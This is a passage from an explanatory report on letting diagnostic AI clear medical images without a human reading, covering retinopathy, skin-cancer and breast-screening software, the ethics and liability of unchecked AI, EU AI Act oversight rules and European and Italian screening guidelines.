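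The trial compared the software with the specialist centre, which had better images than any surgery would, and not with the eye doctors whose examinations it might replace. The FDA authorised relying on the software without a human check because it met a fixed standard. The agency didn't first ask for proof that the software was as accurate as a human expert working under normal conditions.

A person with a positive result should go straight to an eye-care professional. A person with a negative result should be screened again in 12 months, according to Innolitics's record of an updated version from 2021. If the software can't produce a result, staff must repeat the test or refer the patient. In the trial, 33 people had no result or missing output. These rules keep the software from deciding about images it can't assess, but they don't require a second reading of negative results.

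The manufacturer is responsible for much of the supervision. The FDA required a training programme for users and a written protocol stating how large a software change would require a new application. The manufacturer can also agree by contract to accept liability for the software's errors, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

Many of the patients would otherwise have had no examination. An FDA official, quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, said about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor each year. Suppose 100 people in a district have undetected retinopathy that needs referral, and half of them see an eye doctor. Even a perfect doctor would find only 50 cases. Software with 87% sensitivity would find 87 if every clinic in the district used it on everyone with diabetes. But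 if all 100 people would otherwise have seen a specialist who finds 95% of cases, switching to the software would mean missing eight more.

This argument also assumes that people who get a positive result will see a specialist, but someone who skips yearly eye examinations may skip that appointment too. The American Diabetes Association's position reflects this concern. *Taking A New Look at Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that the association's 2026 standards recommend retinal photography for people who can't see an eye-care professional in person. The 2025 standards accepted FDA-authorised AI for reading the photographs if there was a way to refer patients onwards, according to Knowt's study notes, *ADA Standards of Care 2025*.

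The FDA has approved three systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy without a human reading, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, and several more have a CE mark. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients, although several of the researchers work for its manufacturer.

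### Suspicious skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, checks images of moles and other skin marks for signs of cancer. In February 2025, it received a CE mark in Class III, the highest European risk class. In its announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, the company describes DERM as the first AI with legal authority to make clinical decisions about skin cancer without oversight.

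As with ChestLink, relying on DERM without a human check matters most when the software clears a lesion. A dermatologist can examine and biopsy a lesion that DERM flags, but if a clinic lets DERM clear lesions by itself, a patient can leave the cancer pathway without a dermatologist ever seeing the lesion.

The company puts DERM's accuracy in ruling out cancer at 99.8%, and Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* gives 98.9% for dermatologists. If these figures mean the share of all-clears that are correct, they can be high even when many cancers are missed, as with mammograms. For example, if 500 of 10,000 lesions were cancers, software that found 95% of the cancers and cleared 70% of the harmless lesions would give 6,675 all-clears. Of these, 99.6% would be correct, but the software would have missed 25 cancers, or one in 20.

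Sensitivity is therefore more useful. In a 2026 conference poster, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% depending on the type of lesion. These figures come from ordinary referral pathways, which is a strength, but everyone who wrote the poster works for Skin Analytics.

The argument for letting AI decide here is that a shortage of dermatologists delays diagnosis. Medical Brief reports that European health systems average only 30 dermatologists per million people. In the UK, urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer rose by 170% in a decade, and 11% of urgent cases wait more than a month. A dermatologist might be better than the software at examining a melanoma but might not see it until six weeks later.

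The UK's approval is more tentative than Europe's. DERM is certified in Britain as Class IIa, a lower risk class than in Europe. According to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended DERM in May 2025 for early use in the NHS while researchers gather more evidence. Patients' results can then inform a later decision, which adds a check on the system.

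The European permission has since widened. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) describes a Class III version, DERM Zero, that runs on a standard smartphone and that pharmacies could use. The FDA, by contrast, limited IDx-DR to a single camera. The mammography studies described earlier support that caution, because the same AI could lose much of its sensitivity on another manufacturer's machine. Results from hospital photographs are not enough to show how well the software works with a phone in a pharmacy.

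### How does breast screening compare?

The table sets these tasks beside a breast screening programme that would let software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms and have radiologists read the rest.

| | Question for the AI | If the AI does not give an all-clear | After an all-clear | Usual alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | Signs of tuberculosis? | Sputum test | No sputum test | Often no trained reader |
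| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality? | Radiologist reads the X-ray | Final report goes to the patient's doctor | One radiologist |
| Diabetic eye disease | More than mild retinopathy? | Eye specialist | Another test in 12 months | Often no examination |
| Skin lesions | Signs of cancer? | Dermatologist | Patient can leave the cancer pathway | Dermatologist, often after a wait |
| Breast screening | Signs of breast cancer? | Radiologists read the mammogram | Next screen in two or three years | Two radiologists in most European programmes |

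AI that is allowed to decide alone often answers a narrow question, but it doesn't have to. ChestLink has permission to clear chest X-rays without a human reading them, even though it must rule out everything a chest X-ray can show. Breast screening software has a narrower task, so it is easier to test thoroughly. It's hard to see why a regulator that accepts unread chest X-rays would reject unread mammograms on the grounds that the task is too broad.

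All four precedents include a further assessment of patients whom the AI doesn't clear, and so would breast screening. This protects people from the consequences of a false alarm, but it doesn't directly help those with a false all-clear. Where the further assessment is cheap and safe, though, a programme can set a cautious cut-off that misses fewer cases and accept the many false alarms that result. WHO could accept software that flagged most healthy people because a sputum test would then identify the false alarms.

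If the AI only chooses which mammograms radiologists will read, a breast screening programme can be as cautious as ChestLink and clear only the mammograms with very low scores. The rest go to a radiologist, whose reading costs far less than a recall. If the AI also issued recalls by itself, the programme couldn't be this cautious, because it couldn't recall most healthy women for more imaging and biopsies.

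Breast screening differs most from these precedents in its supply of experts. WHO's strongest argument was that software could bring X-ray screening to places without enough readers, and IDx-DR examines people who would otherwise go unexamined. In Europe, women who attend breast screening already have their scans read by two people. The UK is short of radiologists, but its screening programme can replace one of the two readers with AI and still have a person assess every woman, which a clinic with no reader cannot do. ChestLink is the closest precedent, because the hospitals that buy it have radiologists and use the software to save the radiologists' time.

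Authorities have let AI decide alone even where a miss can do serious harm, in part because the alternative was a late reading, a poor one or none. A person with undetected tuberculosis can become seriously ill and infect others, and a missed melanoma can kill. Retinopathy, by contrast, usually progresses slowly, and another test a year later will catch many missed cases in time. A woman whose breast cancer the software misses may wait two or three years for her next screen, one of the longest gaps before a planned second chance to find the disease.

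Misses would be much rarer in breast screening, though. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 to 8,000 examinations that the AI had rated low-risk, whereas one in 23 of IDx-DR's negative results was wrong. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the breast figures leave out cancers that the radiologists also missed and the eye trial included people at unusually high risk. A missed breast cancer is also usually more urgent than a missed case of retinopathy. But a regulator that judged only how often an all-clear is wrong would have more reason to worry about the eye system.

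Breast screening looks most like the tuberculosis case in countries that have mammography machines but hardly anyone to read the images. There, the alternative to AI alone may be no screening, and an AI less accurate than two European radiologists could still find cancers early that would otherwise be missed. Such a programme would still need clinics to examine the women it recalls, surgeons and drugs to treat them, and enough local mammograms with known outcomes to set the AI's cut-off.

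## Is it ethically and legally defensible to follow an AI that no one has checked?

Even when a regulator has allowed autonomous software to be sold, a hospital that relies on it must be able to defend that decision to a patient whose disease the software missed, and possibly to a court. The arguments below assume that the hospital has tested the software and keeps monitoring it, but that no person checks the individual patient's image.

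### The argument from reliability

The case for blind reliance compares AI with tests and drugs that doctors already use. It has five steps:

1. Doctors may act on tests and drugs whose workings they can't inspect.
2. They may do so because there is good evidence that those tests and drugs work.
3. There can be equally good evidence that an AI system works.
4. Doctors may therefore act on an AI's output without knowing how it reached that output.
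5. If a human reading would be no more accurate, they may also do so without one.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) opposes the overall argument but accepts its examples, several of which come from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Similarly, doctors accept a blood sugar result from a laboratory without inspecting the machine or repeating the measurement.

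The history of breast cancer treatment supports the second step. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. The surgeons could explain why they chose the operation, but their patients would have been better off if the choice had been based on evidence.

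For the third step, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes what the evidence could be. Under its theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four things can show this: tests against known answers, checks that its results aren't a quirk of how it was built, its record in earlier use, and the judgement of experts. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends the theory to people and AI working together, and adds that results should stay stable when the software changes.

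This step is the weakest in practice. Berz points out that approval of an AI device gives doctors less assurance than approval of a drug. An aspirin tablet works the same way in every hospital, whereas one breast screening AI's recall rate roughly tripled after an upgrade to the X-ray equipment. The evidence for an AI therefore has to be recent and come from similar patients and machines. This limits where the argument applies but doesn't refute it, much as a drug's licence covers only certain conditions.

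Durán and Jongsma don't accept the fifth step. They argue that reliability justifies believing a result but not acting on it, and that doctors shouldn't follow even a reliable algorithm blindly. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe, so the algorithm's accuracy can't settle who is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this difference between believing a result and acting on it.

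The gap is narrower in breast screening, where the only decision is whether to recall the woman. The service has already decided roughly how suspicious a mammogram must look to justify a recall, and the radiologist doesn't ask the woman how she feels about false alarms. The baby example therefore counts more against letting AI choose treatments than against letting it clear mammograms. But somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer, and they can't decide that from evidence of reliability alone.

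Another problem with the fifth step is that a radiologist can look at a mammogram and sometimes find a cancer that the AI missed, whereas no doctor can estimate blood sugar by looking at the blood. If the AI is as accurate as one radiologist, using it alone is as good as using one radiologist, but it may be worse than using the AI and the radiologist together. The argument is therefore stronger where a single reader is the accepted standard, as in the United States, than in European programmes that promise women two readers.

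### Does a patient need an explanation?

London calls a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnosis harms patients. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, since doctors have to be willing to use it and able to interpret its output. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. If doctors ignore a system they can't understand, a less accurate one they understand may help more patients.

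This is a good argument about AI as an adviser, but it is much weaker when software clears a mammogram by itself, because no doctor has to understand or accept the result. Leaving the doctor out prevents the misunderstandings that worry Hatherley and colleagues, but it also removes someone who might have caught a mistake.

An all-clear is also difficult to explain. Software can mark the spot where it detects a possible tumour, but it has nothing to mark on an image it classifies as normal. Hatherley and colleagues doubt the value of such marks, because the usual methods only approximate what the AI did and a highlighted area gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make clinicians using AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Those benefits also depend on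 a clinician looking at the case.

Explanations may be more useful to the people who test the system. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One model ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. A hospital that used this ranking to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Researchers can look for such a flaw before anyone uses the model, without explaining its result to every patient.

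Human explanations can also be less reliable than they seem. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues' observation that people are often mistaken about their own reasoning and make up reasons afterwards. Still, when a radiologist says that a lump looked like a harmless cyst, a colleague can check that reason against the image. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous AI that can't provide explanations, but not against all medical AI with that limitation.

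### Who is responsible when nobody judged the case?

If a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram, the patient can ask that radiologist to account for it. Some philosophers fear that nobody would be responsible if software missed the cancer and no doctor had judged the scan. They call this a responsibility gap.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners, because they know enough to control how they use them. This argument works well for a doctor who consults an AI about a patient. It is less convincing for a mammogram that no doctor has seen, because the screening service used the AI on all the women it screened, and there may be no doctor who used it on that particular woman.

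Even when no one checks an AI's diagnosis, people can answer for their choice of product, cut-off and monitoring. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, distinguish three situations. The clinician may be mainly at fault for following an obviously implausible result, the manufacturer may be if the system fails despite proper use, and the institution may be if it didn't test the system locally, train its staff or monitor the results. When software clears a mammogram by itself, only the last two situations are likely to apply.

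The woman might still lose something that such an arrangement can't replace. Joshua Hatherley has argued elsewhere that trusting a clinician places moral obligations on that clinician, and that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy in this sense. Mainz disputes this argument in *Medical AI*. Even if Hatherley is right, the woman can trust the people who run the screening programme, and they can have obligations to her.

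She might also lose less than it seems. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour is unlikely to remember any particular one two years later. Radiologists have to look at the old images again to explain a missed cancer, and they can do this just as well with images that the software cleared.

Requiring a doctor to approve every result could make the division of responsibility less fair. Santangelo and colleagues warn that the power to overrule an AI isn't enough if staffing, time pressure or software design makes careful review unrealistic. A radiologist who has to sign off hundreds of all-clears without time to check them would be blamed for errors she had no real chance to prevent. In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) proposes that a physician critically review every AI output and that the law treat the physician and the AI as a single responsible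 entity. The review would ensure that a person had judged the case. But an AI can't pay damages or lose a medical licence, so the physician, hospital and manufacturer would still have to divide the responsibility.

### The same mistake in every clinic

Two equally accurate readers can do different amounts of harm if one's mistakes are more alike than the other's. A radiologist who tends to overlook a certain kind of tumour affects only the women whose images she reads, but an AI used across a whole country may overlook that kind of tumour everywhere.

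An AI may also miss the same tumour repeatedly. Suppose 100 women have a tumour that is visible at two successive screens. Radiologists who miss 20% of tumours at random would miss 20 at the first screen and only four of those again at the second. An AI that misses 20 because it can't recognise that kind of tumour could miss all 20 both times. Both have the same sensitivity at the first screen, but the AI would leave 16 more women undiagnosed after the second. The real difference would be smaller, since radiologists share some blind spots and tumours change as they grow.

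The mistakes may also be concentrated in one group of women. An AI could find 82% of cancers in nine-tenths of women and 62% in the rest, for an overall sensitivity of 80%. A radiologist who found 80% in both groups would be equally accurate on average, but women in the smaller group would be nearly twice as likely to have a cancer missed by the AI. Berz objects to this kind of harm to a few patients for the benefit of many, and argues that the law should protect each patient's rights.

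The reply is that uniform mistakes are easier to find and correct. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the UK minimum, encounters about 30 cancers. At 80% sensitivity she misses six, and at 70% she misses nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI that reads 500,000 mammograms encounters about 3,000 cancers, so the same drop in sensitivity would mean 300 more missed, too many to be due to chance. Once the manufacturer corrects the fault, every clinic that uses the AI benefits, whereas retraining one radiologist helps only her own patients.

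A screening programme learns of many missed cancers only when they appear months or years later, and the AI goes on making the same mistake in the meantime. If radiologists read a random sample of the mammograms the AI had cleared, they would probably see too few cancers to reveal a blind spot. At the MASAI trial's rate of about one cancer in every 5,000 low-scoring mammograms, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two detectable cancers. A better check is to run each new version of the software on a large collection of mammograms of past cancers of many kinds, from many groups of women and types of machine.

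### What do patients accept?

Using even a reliable system may require the patient's agreement. Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis, especially when it largely replaces a professional's judgement. An AI that clears a mammogram no doctor reads plainly replaces that judgement.

English law also requires doctors to disclose material risks, which are those that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz thinks these could include an AI being known to work less well for a group the patient belongs to. If nobody has tested the AI on that group and no problem is known, the duty may not apply. This creates an incentive to test less, because a service that tests its software more thoroughly may have more to disclose.

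Few women seem willing to accept a screening result from AI alone. *Most Women Are Comfortable With AI-Assisted Mammography* (Thompson, 2025) reports a survey of 518 women who had mammograms at a medical centre in Dallas, Texas, in 2023. About 71% were comfortable with AI as a backup to a radiologist, but fewer than 5% were comfortable with AI reading the mammogram alone. Women with more than a college degree, and those who knew more about AI, were twice as likely to accept it. Hispanic and Black women worried more about bias and privacy and were much less likely to accept it.

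The women in the survey all came from one centre and chose to take part, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Their opinions also date from 2023, before the final MASAI results. The survey doesn't show what women would choose if having a radiologist read the mammogram meant a long wait, or if the AI cleared only the least suspicious images.

Women's preference for a radiologist matters because screening works only if they attend, though this preference isn't evidence that radiologists are more accurate. Leaving MASAI's low-scoring mammograms unread would have missed about 2.5% of the cancers found at screening. If the change also led 2.5% of women to stop attending, and they had an average risk of cancer, the programme would miss about the same number of additional cancers. Basak Dogan, one of the researchers behind the Texas survey, raises the same concern about attendance.

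A programme could respect these preferences by telling women how it uses AI and letting them ask for a human reading. Durán and Jongsma make a related point about treatment, attributing the threat to patients' autonomy to a lack of choice rather than to the AI's opacity. But offering this choice could remove most of the benefit. If 95% of the women whose examinations the software labelled normal in the German PRAIM study had asked for a radiologist, only about 3% of all examinations would have gone unread by one.

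The survey therefore gives programmes a strong reason not to introduce blind reliance secretly or suddenly, but a weaker reason to forbid it permanently, because attitudes may change as people learn more about AI. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury that was less inclined to put explanations before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. People may object more to having no doctor involved than to a system they can't understand.

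### Can it be wrong to insist on a human reading?

A human reading can do harm, although most of this debate treats it as the safe choice. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London says that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. Patients are worse off if this overconfidence leads to an extra human reading that makes the final result less accurate.

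A duty to remove the human can arise when the AI is clearly better than the clinician. It is less likely when they are equally accurate, because a human reading then lowers accuracy only if the service settles more than half of their disagreements wrongly. The duty would therefore usually have to depend on drawbacks other than lost accuracy, such as false alarms, delay and the radiologist's time.

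Human checks can lead to many false alarms and take a lot of time. In PRAIM, examinations that the software had labelled normal led to about 94 false alarms for each cancer radiologists found in them. The study's adjusted rates imply fewer than five per cancer for the whole AI group. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in low-scoring mammograms so rarely that finding one would take about 100 hours of reading at 50 mammograms an hour.

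Whether that is a good use of 100 hours depends on what the radiologist would otherwise do. If other patients are waiting for scans that might show cancer, reading low-risk mammograms could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers who study human-AI teams should report both the size of any gain in accuracy and what is given up to achieve it. But a service can't defend leaving mammograms unread by pointing to other patients its radiologists might have helped if it then employs fewer radiologists.

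Delay is a weaker argument for relying on unchecked AI in breast screening than in places with no trained reader. A screening service short of radiologists can have them first read the mammograms that the AI scores highest, so the women least likely to have cancer wait longest. But in a clinic where the alternative to AI is no reading for months, requiring a doctor's reading could leave patients worse off than accepting the software's answer. Anyone who requires one there needs to show that it will happen.

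### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. Berz notes that most diagnostic AI falls into the device classes that need this assessment.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, guard against automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

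These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed them. Santangelo and colleagues give August 2028 as the new date for AI-enabled devices. The EU's rules on medical devices and data protection already apply.

Article 14 doesn't specify whether a hospital can comply by overseeing the system without having anyone read each image, but two features of the text suggest that it can. Oversight must suit the system's autonomy, which would make little sense if the law didn't allow autonomous systems. And for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require similar confirmation for medical diagnoses.

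However, the people in charge must be able to reverse a particular output, and nobody can sensibly reverse an all-clear without seeing the image. Santangelo and colleagues' warning about a power to override that exists only in name applies here too. If the software clears 100,000 mammograms and staff receive only a monthly total, they can't oversee any individual result.

A screening service would have a stronger case if its staff could open any cleared examination, see the score and send the image to a radiologist. The service could also send images to a radiologist automatically when a woman reports a symptom, when the image is of poor quality or when the software's recall rate suddenly changes. It would need enough radiologists to take over if it had to switch the software off. Under those conditions, oversight of the system could plausibly satisfy Article 14, but no court will have tested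 this interpretation for medical devices before the duties apply.

### The American rule for mammograms

In the United States, federal law rules out relying on an unchecked AI to read mammograms, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret them. Under the FDA's regulations, that physician needs a medical licence and special training, and must normally interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. The written report must name the physician who interpreted the images.

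An American clinic can therefore use AI to advise the radiologist or to decide which mammograms the radiologist reads first, but it can't tell a woman her mammogram is normal based on software alone. Having a physician sign the software's result wouldn't solve the problem, because a physician who hasn't looked at the images has arguably not interpreted the mammogram.

The Act requires one physician to read each mammogram, and most American clinics use only one, so they have no second reader whom AI could replace. The Act applies only to mammography, so it did not prevent the FDA from authorising software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Even if the FDA found that an AI could safely clear mammograms by itself, Congress would have to change the law before clinics could rely on it to do so.

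### Could a hospital or doctor be liable?

English law has no special rule for AI diagnosis, so a patient harmed by a missed cancer would usually have to prove negligence. Under the *Bolam* test, from a case decided in 1957, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The 1997 *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz uses these tests to work out when a doctor may, must or must not use an AI and follow its output:

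| | Using the AI | Following its output |
|---|---|---|
| May | It has regulatory approval, suits the patient and is used with valid consent | A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) endorses it, and nothing about the patient casts doubt on the result |
| Must, unless there is a good reason not to | It also has such an endorsement, and doctors know its purpose, training data and limits | The doctor can also understand, in clinical terms, why it gave this result |
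| Must not | It lacks approval, or the case is outside its intended use | The result conflicts with other evidence, or the case is grave and the doctor can neither understand the result nor confirm it |

The conduct in the last row is likely to count as negligent, since a court would look at all the circumstances. The middle row doesn't require blind reliance, because it assumes that the doctor can examine the AI's reasons. The case for a duty to follow the AI is even weaker when the AI is only as accurate as the doctor.

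Berz's account fits a doctor treating a patient better than a service that clears thousands of mammograms. In such a service, no doctor would notice that an all-clear conflicted with the image or try to understand why the software gave it. A missed breast cancer can be fatal, and Berz says doctors shouldn't blindly trust reasoning they can't follow when a patient's life is at stake. She also considers relying on AI riskier when its main purpose is to save time than when it improves diagnosis. That counts against leaving mammograms unread by radiologists if the AI is no more accurate than they are and the main benefit is a lighter workload.

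An endorsement from NICE for this specific use would be the service's best defence. Without one, the service would have to find a responsible body of medical opinion that accepts mammograms that no human has read. The UK screening readers whom de Vries and colleagues surveyed were divided over triage, so such support might exist but isn't certain.

A court would also weigh the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of preventing it and the social value of the activity. Berz cites *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The judges didn't expect the club to stop playing because of such a small risk. A screening service could argue that one missed cancer in 5,000 low-scoring mammograms is a similarly small risk, and that preventing it would take 100 hours of a radiologist's time. The patient could answer that looking at her own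 mammogram would have taken about a minute, and that the harm was far more serious than a blow from a cricket ball. The service would have a stronger argument if it could show that it had used those hours to diagnose other patients sooner.

Repeated mistakes would weaken the service's defence. The first time an AI misses an unusual kind of tumour, the service might say it could not have foreseen the error. But Berz notes that patients could use data from the wider population to show that the AI had failed in the same way before, which would make the harm look preventable. So a service that doesn't look for patterns in its missed cancers takes a legal risk as well as a medical one.

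The patient would still have to prove that a radiologist would probably have spotted the cancer if one had read her mammogram, and that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better outcome. Experts could re-read the stored image, but they would already know that she had cancer, which makes a faint shadow easier to see.

In the EU, she might instead sue the manufacturer for a defective product. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Santangelo and colleagues note that national law still determines whether a professional was at fault and what caused the harm.

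Either kind of case could depend on records. Berz explains that an English court may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer hadn't made the noise measurements that the law required, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing call log didn't help the patient, because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

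The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not appear until the next screen, two or three years later. By then, the service may have updated the software and changed the cut-off. To explain why no doctor looked at a woman's mammogram, the service would need a record of the image, its score, and the cut-off and software version in use when it sent her the all-clear.

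## What have medical societies recommended, and why do they differ?

A hospital can defend its use of AI more easily if a respected medical body has endorsed it. In breast screening, those bodies disagree. A European panel suggests that one radiologist with AI should not replace two radiologists, while ten Italian societies suggest letting AI decide which mammograms need only one radiologist. Neither group has suggested leaving any mammogram unread by a radiologist.

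### How a panel turns evidence into advice

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The European Commission's *Development of the European guidelines* describes how the Commission's breast cancer panel applies it. The panel, which includes clinicians, epidemiologists, guideline specialists and patients or carers, starts with a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. An independent team reviews the research, and the panel then considers 12 criteria, including benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, people's values, cost-effectiveness and feasibility. It records its judgements in an evidence-to-decision table.

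A society's recommendation can depend on what it compares AI with. One radiologist with AI might find more cancers than one radiologist alone but fewer than two. The same evidence would then favour AI in countries where one radiologist normally reads each scan and count against it where two do.

Panels rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the studies are likely to be biased, if the estimates are imprecise, or if the evidence is indirect because it comes from patients or equipment unlike those the recommendation covers. A very low rating means that the true effect could easily be quite different from the estimate, not that the method works badly.

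Panels use "recommend" for strong recommendations, which they expect nearly every programme to follow. They use "suggest" for conditional recommendations, where they expect the right choice to depend on local circumstances or on how people weigh the benefits and harms.

The strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of the evidence. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as printed on 10 July 2026, make only a conditional recommendation for adding a family doctor's signature to screening invitations, despite high-certainty evidence. They also strongly recommend against yearly mammograms for women aged 50 to 69, based on evidence of very low certainty. The panel presumably thought the extra costs and false alarms of yearly screening were much clearer than any extra benefit.

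### The evidence for a second reader

Double reading is the standard against which European panels judge AI, so the case for it matters. The panel's evidence-to-decision table, in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), compares two readers, who use consensus or arbitration when they disagree, with one reader. It gives these estimates per 100,000 mammograms:

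| | One reader | Two readers | Difference | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 460 | 497 | +37 | Moderate |
| Interval cancers | 220 | 172 | −48 | Moderate |
| Women recalled | 6,030 | 6,512 | +482 | Low |
| False alarms | 5,540 | 5,983 | +443 | Low |

On these figures, the second reader causes about 12 false alarms for each extra cancer found. But the panel also had three accuracy studies in which specificity was 96% with two readers and 95% with one. That would mean about 1,000 fewer false alarms per 100,000 mammograms with a second reader, instead of 443 more. Both estimates are compatible with no difference. The panel relied on the estimate less favourable to a second reader and still judged the harm to be small.

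The effect of a second reader probably depends on how experienced the readers are. The panel noted that double reading helped most when readers had little experience, and that it increased recalls and false alarms when both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The UK sets the same minimum for its readers, so the average European estimate may not apply to British screening.

In the three accuracy studies, sensitivity was 83% with two readers and 75% with one. The improvement is within the 5% to 15% range given in an older edition of the European guidelines, according to *Screening mammography*, a Danish study of double reading. However, all three studies used X-ray film, which most European programmes have replaced with digital images. The panel also found no estimate of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer.

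Members disagreed about how to interpret these results. Of the 20 who could vote, 10 called the benefits small, nine called them moderate and one abstained. Fifteen said the balance of benefits and harms probably favoured double reading, two said it clearly did, two said it favoured neither option and one abstained. Two other members could not vote because they had not given the Commission the information it requested about their interests.

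The panel also considered costs and women's preferences. Reading a digital mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, so the panel thought reading was probably a small part of a programme's total cost. But its only usable study of costs came from Spain, and it concluded that double reading might not be cost-effective everywhere. In a French interview study, 27 of 48 women had chosen the organised programme, which they trusted because a second radiologist checks negative mammograms. The other 21 preferred to arrange their own screening.

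The panel's recommendation for double reading was conditional, with moderate certainty. It made no strong recommendation because only one of the studies had used digital mammography.

Requiring proof that AI saves lives before using it therefore holds AI to a higher standard than the European panel applied to the second radiologist. The estimates do support a more modest requirement that AI preserve most of the reduction in interval cancers.

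### The European recommendations on AI

In the July 2026 printing, the panel compares two uses of AI with double reading without AI. It suggests using double reading supported by AI and suggests not using single reading supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional, and the certainty is very low for both.

These answers are consistent with each other. Adding AI to two radiologists keeps both human readings, whereas single reading with AI removes one. When the evidence is very weak, a panel may reasonably prefer the change that keeps more of a method it already trusts. But adding AI also adds work, because radiologists have more cases to discuss and no fewer to read, as in ScreenTrustCAD.

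"Single reading supported by artificial intelligence" could mean that a radiologist sees the AI's advice, or that the radiologist and the AI give separate verdicts. The experiments described earlier showed that these can produce quite different results. The MASAI trial mixed single and double reading, so its method doesn't fit either European question. The guidelines have no question about this kind of triage, or about letting software clear mammograms alone.

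The panel's evidence is also old. The AI recommendations appear to date from 2022, before MASAI had published any results. An undated AuntMinnieEurope article, *Mammography's landscape continues to evolve in Europe*, dates the most recent update of the screening guidelines to May 2023, also before the first MASAI paper. The European Commission's July 2024 and 2026 printings have the same wording on AI, although between them the panel revised its advice on women with dense breasts and added a recommendation on a shortened MRI scan.

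The final MASAI paper appeared online on 31 January 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). The panel may have examined the paper since then and decided to keep its own wording, but nothing in the July 2026 text suggests that it did.

By the panel's figures, dropping the second reader without a replacement would raise interval cancers from 172 to 220 per 100,000, an increase of 28%. In MASAI, the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 18%. The AI-supported method therefore probably preserves at least some of the second reader's benefit, though the trial can't rule out a loss of more than half of it. The comparison is rough, because the older studies behind the panel's figures used film and their estimate of the increase ranges from 5% to 56%.

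### Italy's different answer

Ten Italian societies have gone further than the European panel. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* names them, and they include societies of radiologists, oncologists, epidemiologists and medical physicists. Their guideline makes three suggestions, none of them binding:

- Programmes should use AI to select which mammograms two radiologists read and which only one reads.
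- They should not replace the second radiologist with AI.
- They should add AI to human reading to find more cancers early.

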